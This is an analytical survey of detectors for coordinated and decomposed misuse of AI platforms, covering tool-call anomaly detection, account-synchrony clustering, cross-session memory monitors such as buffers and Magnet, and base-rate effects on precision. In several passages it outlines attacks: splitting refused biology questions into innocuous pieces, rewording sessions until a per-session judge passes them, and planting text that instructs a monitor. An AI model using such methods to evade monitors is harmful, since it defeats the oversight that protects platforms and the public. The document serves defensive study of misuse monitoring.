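*TraceAegis* (2025) adapts anomaly detection to agents. It extracts each tool's input and output and the order of the calls from records collected at a gateway, a point in the network through which the agent's tool calls pass. It then classifies the whole run as normal or abnormal. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or internal reasoning, which a defender may not be allowed to see. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), the system has an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. This makes it less appealing, since someone has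 to prepare examples for every kind of work the agents do.

Zavrak also ran tests that show how much such detectors depend on what the log contains. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had tampered with a tool's inputs, outputs, or both. The agents worked on 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or querying a database. Zavrak trained classifiers on labelled examples of both kinds of session, so this was not strictly anomaly detection, but it does test whether tool-call logs hold enough information to find an attack.

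The results are AUROC scores, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the classifier could use | Tested on new tasks | Tested on a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a code computed from the arguments | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| The text of arguments and responses | 0.891 | 0.992 |

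On new tasks, the classifier without the text did only slightly better than guessing. A log recorded with OpenTelemetry's default settings would contain even less information than that classifier had.

The gap between the columns shows that published scores can be too high. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, the same tasks appeared in training and testing, so the classifier could learn which tools went with which task. The lower figures are a better guide to performance on a platform, which gets new customers with new tasks all the time.

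The order of calls in a session mattered less than one might expect. Zavrak's best result on new tasks, 0.975, came from a method that pooled the text of all the calls and ignored their order. Neural networks that used the links between calls reached 0.917. Training first on normal sessions alone, which is closer to how *DeepLog* works, did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples the detector needed.

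These figures may still be too high. The normal sessions came from eight AI models, while all the attacks targeted one model, so a classifier could have learned partly to recognise that model's style. The attacks also differ from coordinated misuse. In these attacks, someone had interfered with an honest user's agent, which may leave odd-looking inputs or responses. A dishonest user directing his own agent has no need to tamper with it, and its calls may all be consistent with one another.

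Zavrak mentions another detector for agent logs, trained on 35,000 synthetic records. It flagged 66.7 percent of harmless cases, which would make it useless on almost any platform.

### Accounts that act in step

All these methods score one account or session at a time. Some of the most convincing evidence for anomaly detection comes from methods that compare accounts. The best-documented of these is SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues built and used at Facebook and Instagram and described in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014).

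Statistical anomaly detection is based on the observation that people who run many accounts tend to use them at about the same time, because they rent a limited number of machines and often have a deadline, such as delivering a certain number of "likes" within a week. In one week of data, 450 accounts that advertised diet pills uploaded their photos in bursts from a few network addresses, while the uploads of 450 ordinary users were spread over the week and came from many more addresses.

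SynchroTrap reduces each action to the account, the time and a third item, such as the network address or the page the user liked. Two actions by different accounts match if the third item is the same and the times are close, for example within an hour. The software divides the number of matches by the total number of distinct actions the two accounts took, counting each matched pair once. The result, called Jaccard similarity, runs from 0 for accounts with no matched actions to 1 for accounts whose actions all match.

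SynchroTrap linked any two accounts whose similarity was above a threshold and treated each set of connected accounts as a group. Two accounts could end up in the same group because both resembled a third, even if they didn't resemble each other. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, too many to compare every pair, so SynchroTrap compared only accounts that shared a network address or a target. It processed each day's data separately and combined the results weekly.

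In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than 2 million accounts in total. Facebook's security team inspected random samples and confirmed that 99 to 100 percent of the accounts in them were malicious, depending on the type of activity. Facebook's existing methods had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts SynchroTrap found, though two of the five types of activity had no dedicated method before. The number of malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed is unknown.

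The high precision came partly from ignoring small groups. The security team set a minimum size of 200 accounts because almost all accounts in larger groups turned out to be malicious. On the invented platform, the same minimum would exclude all six of the operator's accounts.

### Two accounts on the invented platform

A simpler version of this test can be done by hand. A2 and A6 share neither a card nor a network range, so the rule in the previous section couldn't connect them. Suppose each was active in 60 of the 168 hours in a week, and both were active in 54 of the same hours.

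If the two accounts chose their hours independently and at random, they would share an average of 60 × 60 / 168 hours, or about 21, with a standard deviation of about 3. They actually share 54, which is almost 11 standard deviations above that average. Their Jaccard similarity is 54 / (60 + 60 − 54), or 0.82, compared with about 0.22 expected by chance. This looks like very strong evidence that the same person or program controls both accounts.

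The weakness is in the assumption that all 168 hours are equally likely. Most people work in the daytime, and many firms close at weekends. If both accounts choose their 60 hours from a shorter working week, they will overlap much more without any connection:

| Hours in which both accounts might be active | Shared hours expected by chance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 168 hours | 21.4 | 3.0 |
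| 12 daytime hours, every day (84 hours) | 42.9 | 1.9 |
| 7 am to 9 pm, Monday to Friday (70 hours) | 51.4 | 1.0 |

In the last case, about 3 percent of unrelated pairs would share 54 hours or more. Five hundred honest customers keeping such hours in one time zone would form nearly 125,000 pairs, about 3,800 of which would look at least as closely synchronised as A2 and A6.

Scheduled jobs cause even more overlap. Two unrelated firms may both run a job from midnight to 8 am every night. Both are then active in the same 56 hours each week, so their similarity is 1, the maximum, and higher than that of the operator's pair.

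The number of pairs makes this worse. The platform's 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, and the operator's six accounts make up 15 of them. Even if all accounts were independent and each was active for 60 hours, an alert set at three standard deviations would flag tens of thousands of pairs by chance, though almost certainly none would share as many as 54 hours. And if one pair in 10,000 kept nearly the same hours for an innocent reason, investigators would have about 5,000 such pairs to check.

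Defenders can improve the test by comparing each pair with other accounts that keep similar hours, or by matching activity to the minute or second. In the invented log, requests from A1, A2 and A6 arrive within about a second of one another. If that happened all day, a shared working week wouldn't explain it. But jobs that many customers schedule for midnight could also match this closely, so defenders would have to give less weight to popular starting times.

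They can also compare fewer pairs. If the platform followed Cao and colleagues and compared only accounts with a shared card or network range, it would test seven of the operator's 15 pairs and a small fraction of everyone else's, but it would never compare A6 with anything. If the rule had already found A1 to A5, an analyst could instead compare those five with every other account, which would take about 50,000 comparisons rather than 50 million. At the same rate of innocent matches, this would produce about five misleading pairs, few enough to check by hand.

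### Starting from the overall pattern

In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) first look for a change in the platform's overall results, and only then for the accounts behind it. In their example of product reviews, someone who wants to inflate a product's rating can use accounts that all look normal, but has to change the ratings to succeed.

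For each product, the software takes a batch of ratings and compares it with the product's usual mix of one to five stars. At this stage it doesn't know who wrote the reviews. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average number of stars by which the ratings would have to move to turn one mix into the other. Even an honest batch differs somewhat from the usual mix, so the software subtracts the difference expected by chance:

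```
evidence for a batch = distance from the usual mix
                       - distance expected by chance

account's score = sum, over all batches, of
                  (its ratings in the batch × evidence for the batch)
```

Evidence can be positive or negative. An honest reviewer should collect some of each, so being active is not enough to get a high score. An account that keeps appearing in manipulated batches should collect mostly positive evidence and rise to the top of the ranking.

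Guo and colleagues tested this on real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Because nobody knows which reviews are fake, they inserted their own attacks, replacing six ratings in a batch of 30 with five stars and assigning the six to invented accounts. They compared each invented account with a twin that had the same history in the unaltered batches. With eight appearances per account, the score separated attackers from twins with an AUROC of 0.744.

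Another version of the attack made six ratings more extreme without changing the batch's average. The method did better here, with an AUROC of 0.909, while a method that used only averages could do no better than guessing. Only 55.7 percent of the altered batches gave positive evidence, but after eight batches 90.9 percent of the attackers scored higher than their twins. This is useful for catching patient operators, since weak signs added up when the same accounts kept returning.

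A more realistic test was less encouraging. Guo and colleagues mixed the invented accounts with about 1.68 million real ones. To find half of the invented accounts, an investigator working from the top of the list would have to inspect 5,144 accounts using their method, but only 907 if the list were ranked by number of reviews. Each invented account had eight reviews, unusually many for this part of Amazon, so ranking by review count worked well. Their method still ranked the typical invented account above about 93 percent of real accounts with exactly eight reviews.

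Ordinary drift in customers' ratings was also a problem. Later batches with no inserted attack still had average evidence of 0.104, because ratings had moved away from the older ones that the software used for comparison. The main inserted attack added only 0.076 on average. In another test, replacing three ratings made the attackers' scores lower than their twins', because the change tended to bring the batch closer to the product's usual mix.

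The method may also fit AI platforms less well than review sites, because a person who copies a model's answers doesn't need to change any overall figure. Their requests might shift the mix of topics or prompt lengths, but the effect could be small. If accounts on the invented platform averaged 40 requests a day, the operator's 5,400 would be just over 1 percent of all traffic.

Guo and colleagues present their score as a way to rank accounts for investigation and as an addition to other methods. One test included coordinated accounts that distorted ratings and others that repeatedly reviewed the same products together. In that test, a measure of joint activity reached an AUROC of 0.750 alone and 0.874 when combined with their score.

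### Misuse that nobody described

Supporters of anomaly detection can make a strong argument from these group methods, which don't need a rule containing the name, tool or prompt of a particular campaign. Cao and colleagues didn't have to know that someone would advertise diet pills or what a fake account's profile would look like. Their system also found real people's accounts that attackers had taken over. In a sample from one of the five activities, attackers had gained control of 43 percent of the malicious accounts with malware and 21 percent by tricking the owner. A check for fake sign-up details would have missed most of these.

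Likewise, a defender may be able to detect coordinated use of an AI model only by comparing accounts. Anthropic reported coordinated timing, which suggests that at least some operators leave this kind of evidence.

Anomaly detection still requires its designers to foresee where misuse will show up in the logs, though this is easier than foreseeing the misuse itself. Designers chose to compare accounts by time and network address because they understood that attackers share machines and work to deadlines. The features for the isolation forest also had to be chosen, and it can't find misuse that those features don't reflect. Like rules, these methods have little evidence to use when a user splits a harmful project into ordinary questions, because volume, timing and prompt lengths may all be normal.

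### Unusual and malicious

Network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the best-known objection to anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why so few organisations used anomaly detectors despite so much academic research on them. Part of their answer was that machine learning is much better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, while an anomaly detector usually learns only from ordinary activity and must treat everything else as suspicious.

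Unusual activity is often harmless. A customer's traffic may rise twentyfold because someone stole its API key or because its product has become popular. Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the distance between a statistical finding and what it means for the defender. They also noted that normal network traffic varies enormously, that an analyst has to spend time investigating each false alarm, and that good test data is scarce. All of these problems apply to AI platforms, where customers constantly build new products and switch models.

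One reply is to narrow the search. Sommer and Paxson themselves advised designers to choose a particular kind of attack and explain why it should look different from normal use. SynchroTrap follows this advice fairly closely. It ignores most unusual behaviour and looks for one pattern that ordinary Facebook users have very little reason to produce, but attackers have a clear economic reason to. Its precision of at least 99 percent shows that an anomaly detector can be accurate enough for a large company to use.

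Another reply is to make mistakes less harmful to honest users. Facebook gave many of the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged a test to prove that a human was present, rather than closing them all. The test takes an honest user a few seconds. However, some accounts passed it and returned to the campaigns, and between 5 and 15 percent of the detected accounts were caught twice. An AI provider could similarly slow down an account or ask for proof of identity before banning it.

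AI providers may also be able to close some of the semantic gap by reading the prompts. If a detector flags six accounts as coordinated, a reviewer can check whether they are all asking for the same kind of answer. Network defenders often can't do this because much of the traffic is encrypted. This works only if the provider keeps the text and has the right to read it, and a developer whose model runs on another company's cloud may have neither the text nor that right.

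These replies to Sommer and Paxson are stronger for large groups than for single accounts, and stronger for Facebook than for an AI platform. Hundreds of people rarely synchronise their actions on Facebook for a week by accident, but many honest API customers are programs that start on the hour, repeat the same prompt thousands of times and run all night. A provider would have to measure how often such customers synchronise by chance before it could expect precision close to SynchroTrap's, and Cao and colleagues could not publish the settings that Facebook used.

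## The case for tracking what each user obtains across sessions

Suppose the user of account B1 on the invented platform is splitting a harmful project into ordinary questions. Metadata rules and anomaly detection would probably both miss this, because the harm comes from combining the answers. Supporters of a third approach conclude that a monitor has to read the text and keep a record of what each user's earlier sessions contained.

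### Harmless pieces of a harmful task

Decomposition is hard to detect because honest users make the same individual requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) give the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. These applicants used OpenAI's models to write cover letters and answer interview questions, as honest applicants also do.

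Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how much decomposition helps an attacker and how well a defender can detect it. An attacker has a reason to split up a question only if strong models refuse it and weak models can't answer it. Existing test questions didn't meet both conditions. An attacker could answer some of them with a web search or a weak model that has no safeguards. Others didn't trigger safeguards. For example, two Claude models answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice set on subjects related to misuse.

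The team therefore built a new set, *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, by having GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones. They started with 4,800 candidates and kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed on the answer. Claude models refused 1,227 of these. The last filter kept only questions that weaker models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions, about 1 percent of the candidates. No expert confirmed the answers, so some may be wrong.

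When the team asked GPT-5 these questions directly, it answered only 1.3 percent correctly because it refused nearly all of them. They had a weak model split each question, send the pieces to GPT-5 and combine the answers. The best version of this method answered 50.6 percent of the questions correctly, while the weak model alone did little better than guessing. However, GPT-5 answered only 48.3 percent of the pieces, so many of them must have looked more suspicious than the attacker intended.

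The next test was whether a detector could recognise the pieces one at a time. The detector was Llama Guard 3, a small model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. It had to distinguish pieces of the refused questions from pieces of ordinary WMDP questions. For comparison, the team also tested it on jailbreaks, prompts worded to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse. The results are AUROC scores, for which 0.5 is guessing:

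| Prompts to detect | Llama Guard as released | After training on the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Decompositions | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The detector had an unusual advantage because its training examples came from the same attacks as the test prompts. Even so, it ranked a harmless piece above a harmful one about a quarter of the time. The test was hard in one respect, because the harmless pieces came from questions on similar subjects, which are more difficult to tell apart from harmful ones than unrelated requests, such as those for recipes.

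### Choosing what to remember

A monitor could reread each user's most recent prompts. Brown and colleagues found that this works well when about half of an attacker's prompts are harmful. It fails when the attacker mixes in many more harmless prompts, because the older harmful ones are then no longer among those the monitor rereads.

Their alternative is a buffer that holds the 30 most suspicious prompts from a user's whole history. The trained Llama Guard scores each prompt, and a model then reads the buffer and decides whether the user is harmful. To test this, the team created artificial users by drawing 10 to 400 prompts for each.

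With the buffer, the AUROC of the small Llama Guard model rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while that of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at classifying single prompts but better at classifying a collection, which suggests that a memory is useful only if the model using it can relate the entries to one another.

The buffer did less well when the team diluted the attacks. The following table shows precision when the detector is set to find 90 percent of the misuse:

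| Harmful share of the attacker's prompts | Judging single prompts | Judging the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Brown and colleagues point out that the buffer's precision stays about the same however rare harmful prompts become. But that precision is low throughout, with more than four in five flags wrong.

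There may also be a less favourable reason for the steady figures. If these artificial users had at most 400 prompts each, as in the main test, then at a rate of 1 in 4,000 most attackers would have sent no harmful prompts. The detector could find 90 percent of them only by flagging nearly everyone, and its precision would then be the share of attackers in the test. Setting the detector to find 99 percent of the misuse hardly changed the buffer's precision, which fits this explanation. The paper's false-positive rates don't help to settle the question, because each equals one minus the precision.

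### Reading the whole history

Some current models can read a million tokens at once, so a provider could give a model a user's entire history and ask whether it adds up to an attack. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this approach with a judge that reads each session alone and with a buffer of 50 messages. All three used the same Claude model.

The comparison used a new benchmark, CSTM-Bench, with 26 types of attack on companies' AI agents. Some attacks escalate gradually, while others request unrelated fragments that are harmful only together. Others pass forbidden data through a harmless-looking step such as a summary. A few also plant text that becomes an instruction to the monitor once the sessions are joined. Azarafrooz gave each agent one of seven roles with written prohibitions to make clear what counts as a violation. For example, a customer-support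 agent must not reveal internal systems. Many of these attacks harm the company that runs the agent, but B1's owner wants prohibited help from the model, so the results apply only partly to his case.

The benchmark has two splits, each with 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones. Half of the harmless scenarios imitate the shape of an attack, for example with a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. The "dilution" split surrounds the attack messages with ordinary sessions. Attack scenarios average about 24 sessions, but only about four messages belong to the attack.

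For the "cross-session" split, a second model reworded the sessions that the per-session judge had flagged. It kept concrete details such as file names and tried up to six times to get each session past the judge. This produced 12 attacks in which the judge found nothing wrong with any single session. (One passage in the paper gives this number as 14, but the results fit 12.)

| What the detector read | Attacks caught, dilution split (of 26) | Attacks caught, cross-session split (of 26) | False alarms (of 28) |
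|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| The whole history | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| A buffer of 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The per-session judge caught every attack in the first split, but it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. A model that read the whole history raised fewer false alarms but didn't catch more attacks. In the second split, it found five of the 12 attacks that the per-session judge missed, but missed six that the per-session judge caught. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, meaning that the few signs of an attack got lost among ordinary messages. The model didn't run out of space, since the longest history filled less than 15 percent of what it could read.

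CSTM-Bench combines accuracy and cost in one score:

```
score = 0.7 × F1 + 0.3 × buffer stability
```

F1 here combines recall with the share of harmless scenarios that raised no alarm, instead of the usual precision. Buffer stability is the average share of the buffer that stays the same, in the same order, from one check to the next. It affects how much computation the model needs, because the model can reuse earlier computation for unchanged text at the start of a prompt.

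The combined score can be misleading because the whole-history detector, which has no buffer, automatically received the maximum stability score. In the dilution split, it scored 0.868 overall and the buffer scored 0.775, even though the buffer caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Azarafrooz acknowledges this and recommends comparing F1 alone, which was 0.812 for the whole-history detector and 0.926 for the buffer.

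These results are weak evidence that a buffer is better than the whole history. In the cross-session split, the 95 percent confidence intervals for recall are roughly 54 to 86 percent for the buffer and 32 to 68 percent for the whole history, which overlap considerably. The data are also synthetic, and Azarafrooz, who works for the company Intrinsec AI, has not released the code for the buffer.

### Recording capabilities

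A buffer has to rank messages by how suspicious they look, but a piece of a split task may look suspicious only once the user has the other pieces. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes recording what the user has obtained and judging it later.

In this system, experts list the attacks they are worried about and the capabilities each one requires. A capability is something the assistant produces at one step of an attack, which the user can combine with the results of other steps. After each session, a language model checks whether the assistant's output provided each capability on the list. The results form a row of ones and zeros, called a vector.

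Magnet then combines a user's vectors with a logical OR, so a capability counts as obtained if any session produced it. It flags the user when the obtained capabilities include a chosen share of those needed for any one attack. Isak and Dressman leave out the user's prompts because a user can claim an innocent purpose but will find it harder to disguise what the model produced.

Suppose the list contains five capabilities, P to T. Attack X requires P, Q, R and S, attack Y requires S and T, and Magnet flags anyone who has at least three-quarters of what an attack requires. B1's first five sessions look like this:

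```
             P  Q  R  S  T
Session 1    1  0  0  0  0
Session 2    0  0  0  0  0
Session 3    0  0  1  0  0
Session 4    1  0  0  0  0
Session 5    0  1  0  0  0
--------------------------
Inventory    1  1  1  0  0
```

No session produces more than one capability, so a judge that reads each session alone would have little basis for flagging any of them. After session 5, B1 has three of the four capabilities for attack X and none for attack Y, and Magnet flags the account. The harmless second session and the fourth, which only repeats P, do not affect this result. The alert also includes a reason that a reviewer can check, much like an alert from a written rule.

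### How well Magnet worked

Isak and Dressman generated attacks by having nine models work on two prohibited tasks, building a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon. An attempt counted as successful if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7 percent of attempts succeeded when the whole task was in one prompt, 26 percent when the steps were spread over one conversation, and 37.4 percent when each step had its own session. Splitting the task made no meaningful difference for two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

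They then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session alone. Another compressed the user's history to the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the listed attacks, and a model judged those messages together. The third was Magnet. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash. The paper's text doesn't state Magnet's precision, but it follows from the other two figures:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
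|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from having any memory of earlier sessions. Compressing the history raised recall by more than 27 percentage points, and Magnet added three more. If about half of the scenarios were attacks, those three points amount to about five attacks, which could easily be due to chance. The study gives good evidence for remembering earlier sessions but only weak evidence for recording capabilities instead of messages.

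The harmless scenarios came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, which also limits what can be concluded from the precision figures. Honest professionals whose work resembles an attack would be a harder test. For example, a web developer may build several things in a year that also appear on a list for phishing. Precision would also be lower on a real platform than in the test, because misuse there is rare.

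### Harmless and repeated messages

Isak and Dressman argue that Magnet has a greater advantage when a user's history contains a lot of irrelevant material. But when they added more and more harmless sessions to the attack scenarios in one test, all three detectors performed about as well as before. This contradicts their claim in the introduction that such additions make the compressed-history detector less reliable.

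Another test filled the history with copies of the messages from one attack session. It used a random sample of 100 attacks:

| Copies of the session | Compressed history, recall | Magnet, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Magnet was clearly ahead at one copy, tied at five copies and one point ahead at ten. It was nine points behind at 15 copies, but more than 20 points ahead at both 20 and 25.

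The differences in the first four rows may be mostly noise. With 100 attacks, each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, and there is no obvious reason why repeating a session should have raised the compressed-history detector's recall from 59 to 70 percent. The differences in the last two rows are harder to attribute to chance, and they have a plausible explanation. This detector keeps only 20 messages, and copies can take up most of that space.

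Magnet's recall varied between 62 and 73 percent, even though copies shouldn't affect it at all. It combines the language model's answers using OR, which ignores repetition. One possible reason for the variation is that the model doesn't always give the same answers about what a session produced.

### Errors that stay in the record

OR also makes mistakes permanent. Suppose that in each harmless session, the language model has a 1 percent chance of wrongly recording any particular capability, and that these errors are independent. An honest user then risks acquiring three of the four capabilities for attack X by mistake:

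| Harmless sessions | Chance that a given capability is wrongly recorded | Chance of at least three of the four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 53.5% |

The real error rate could be much lower, but the risk of a false flag grows with every session, so it is higher for long-time customers than for new ones. Magnet's dilution test doesn't measure this risk, because it added harmless sessions to attackers' histories, not honest users' histories. A provider could let old entries expire, but this would also help a patient attacker. If the provider still has the relevant outputs, a safer option would be to have someone reread them before acting on a flag.

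### Whether the flag comes in time

A monitor that detects an attack only after the user has obtained the last piece may help with an investigation, but it doesn't prevent the harm. Magnet can flag a user who has only some of the pieces, though its results don't show how early it flags them. CSTM-Bench is meant to reward detection before an attack's final step, but only six of its 26 attack types have that step labelled. For the other 20, detection at any point counts.

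*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) examined timing more closely. In the study, a language model acted out 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, all split into smaller requests. Each task took place in one continuous conversation, so the results don't show how well a monitor can connect separate sessions.

A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for one that read only the agent's current message. Memory therefore helped less than one might expect from Brown and colleagues' results, perhaps because an agent's actions reveal more than a user's questions do.

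Pramod and colleagues then checked when each monitor raised its first alarm. They counted that alarm as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the task. With false alarms limited to at most 10 percent of harmless conversations, the best monitor's first alarm was well timed in 49.5 percent of harmful ones. Most of the badly timed alarms were too early. An early alarm can still stop an attack, but it leaves the provider with only preparatory steps as evidence, which may not justify a ban.

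The monitors also mistakenly flagged conversations in which the agent refused. In one test, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have done something harmful. With most of the models tested, monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations. A refused request may reveal something about the user's intentions, but a monitor that tracks what users have obtained shouldn't count it.

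### Lists of attacks are also rules

Magnet's lists are in effect rules about content, because whoever writes them has to foresee what an attack consists of. Magnet can't flag anyone for an attack that nobody has listed. Isak and Dressman acknowledge this and compare their system to signature-based detection, which looks for known threats. They tested Magnet on only two kinds of harm, so the results are little evidence of how hard it would be to write good lists for other areas.

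A list of capabilities can cover more than a list of suspicious questions. An expert has to know which components an attack needs, but not how users will ask for them, in what order or over how many weeks. This partly answers the objection that rule writers would have to anticipate many combinations of harmless-looking questions.

A buffer doesn't need a separate list for each attack. However, the buffer Brown and colleagues built depends on a classifier they trained on the same kind of decomposition it later had to detect, so an attack with unfamiliar pieces might never enter the buffer.

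### Identity, cost and privacy

Both Magnet and the buffer that Brown and colleagues built assume that each user has one stable ID. If B1's owner had run sessions 1, 3 and 5 from three different accounts, each inventory would contain only one of the four capabilities for attack X. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor's memory helps only if it covers the same requests whose answers someone is combining. Per-account memory can split one attacker into several users, and a single platform-wide memory can merge unrelated people into one apparent attacker.

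The second problem can occur even within one account. If a company serves thousands of people through a single API key, its inventory would contain everything any of them had obtained. Magnet might then flag the company even if no single person had obtained more than one capability.

Reading content also costs money, though the amount depends on the design. If a user has 200 sessions of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that rereads the whole history after every session processes about 20 million tokens in total, although caching can reduce the cost. Magnet reads each session's output once, so it processes at most 200,000. But for a large provider, even one reading means running a second model over nearly everything its main models produce.

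Most of the users who lose privacy are honest. To find the six dishonest accounts on the invented platform, a content monitor would also have to read the conversations of 9,994 honest ones. Pramod and colleagues call such monitors a form of surveillance and warn that theirs aren't ready to control real traffic. Magnet can reduce how much text a provider keeps, since its inventory needs only one bit for each capability. But a record that someone has obtained three of the four components of a weapon is itself sensitive, and without the original text, the user has no good way to contest it.

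A developer can't build a buffer or an inventory if it doesn't receive the text, which can happen when its model runs on another company's cloud.

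## How detection performance is measured when misuse is rare

Magnet had a precision of about 95 percent in its test, but that figure would be far lower on a real platform, where nearly all users are honest. Anyone comparing detectors therefore needs to know how common misuse was in each test.

### Bayes' rule

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. On a platform with N accounts, the detector correctly flags r × b × N of them and wrongly flags f × (1 − b) × N. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

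```
precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 - b))
```

This is Bayes' rule. It is often easier to use with odds:

```
odds that a flagged account = odds before the alert × (r / f)
is misusing the platform      
                            = (b / (1 - b)) × (r / f)
```

An alert multiplies the odds of misuse by r/f, where r is the share of dishonest accounts the detector flags and f is the share of honest accounts it flags. If r is 75 percent and f is 3.6 percent, the odds rise by a factor of about 21. When half of all accounts are dishonest, the odds rise from 1:1 to 21:1, a precision of 95 percent. When one account in 10,000 is dishonest, they rise from 1:9,999 to 21:9,999, and precision is only 0.2 percent.

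### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this rule to computer break-ins. He imagined a small organisation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins, so the base rate is 0.002 percent. On those assumptions, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate:

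| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision if recall is 100% | Precision if recall is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1% |

Catching every break-in instead of 70 percent of them only slightly raises the share of alerts that are real, while a tenfold increase in false alarms makes most alerts false. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

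He also needed to know how many false alarms a person will tolerate. He found no experiments on security staff, so he turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most people would stop trusting a detector well before half of its alarms were false.

Axelsson then compared his requirement of one false alarm in 100,000 events with the test results published at the time. The statistical anomaly detectors raised false alarms at least ten times as often as the requirement allowed. The best system that looked for known attacks came close to meeting it, but that test used simulated traffic.

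Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate in this argument is an assumption, and that someone using a stolen identity may affect far more records than he had allowed for. The same can happen with coordinated misuse. On the invented platform, the operator of A1 to A6 controls 0.06 percent of the accounts but sends about 1 percent of the requests, so misuse is less rare when the detector counts requests rather than accounts.

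### Magnet on a million accounts

Isak and Dressman describe their 336 test scenarios as balanced but don't print how many were attacks. The scores make an even split very likely. With 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, the results of all three detectors correspond to whole numbers of cases:

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 168) | False alarms (of 168) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
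| Each session alone | 75 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Compressed history | 121 | 7 | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 3.6% |

Suppose a provider runs Magnet on a million accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers. It would find 75 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 36,000 legitimate accounts. About one alert in 480 would be correct, a precision of 0.2 percent. To raise precision to 50 percent at the same recall, the provider would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about 1 in 13,000.

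The figure of 36,000 is uncertain because it is based on six false alarms. A 95 percent confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 1.6 to 7.6 percent, or 16,000 to 76,000 honest customers flagged. Even if Magnet had raised no false alarms in the 168 harmless scenarios, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.8 percent. To show that a detector flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest accounts, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

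Providers have enough cases in their own logs to estimate a detector's false-positive rate without labeling any of them. Nearly all of their customers are honest, so if a detector flags 2 percent of accounts in an ordinary month, its false-positive rate is about 2 percent.

### Requiring two signals

A provider could instead act only on accounts that two detectors both flag. The second detector could be *RulePilot*-style rules, anomaly scores or a content monitor. Suppose each detector has a recall of 75 percent and a false-positive rate of 3.6 percent, and that their errors are independent. Of the accounts the first detector flags, the second would also flag 75 percent of the 75 misusers, or about 56, and 3.6 percent of the 36,000 honest accounts, or about 1,300.

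Independence is a strong assumption. Two detectors may both react to heavy automated use, for example, and so flag many of the same honest customers. The table shows what happens if the second detector flags 20 or 50 percent of the honest accounts that the first one flagged, instead of 3.6 percent:

| Signals required | Misusers found (of 100) | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
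| One | 75 | 36,000 | 0.2% |
| Two, independent | 56 | 1,300 | 4.2% |
| Two, with 20% of false alarms shared | 56 | 7,200 | 0.8% |
| Two, with 50% of false alarms shared | 56 | 18,000 | 0.3% |
| Three, independent | 42 | 47 | 47% |

If the detectors share half of their false alarms, the second one barely improves precision, and the provider still misses 19 misusers it would otherwise have found. Such overlap is common because signals that look separate can have the same innocent cause, as with the network range, sign-up times and nightly batch of the small firm with four accounts.

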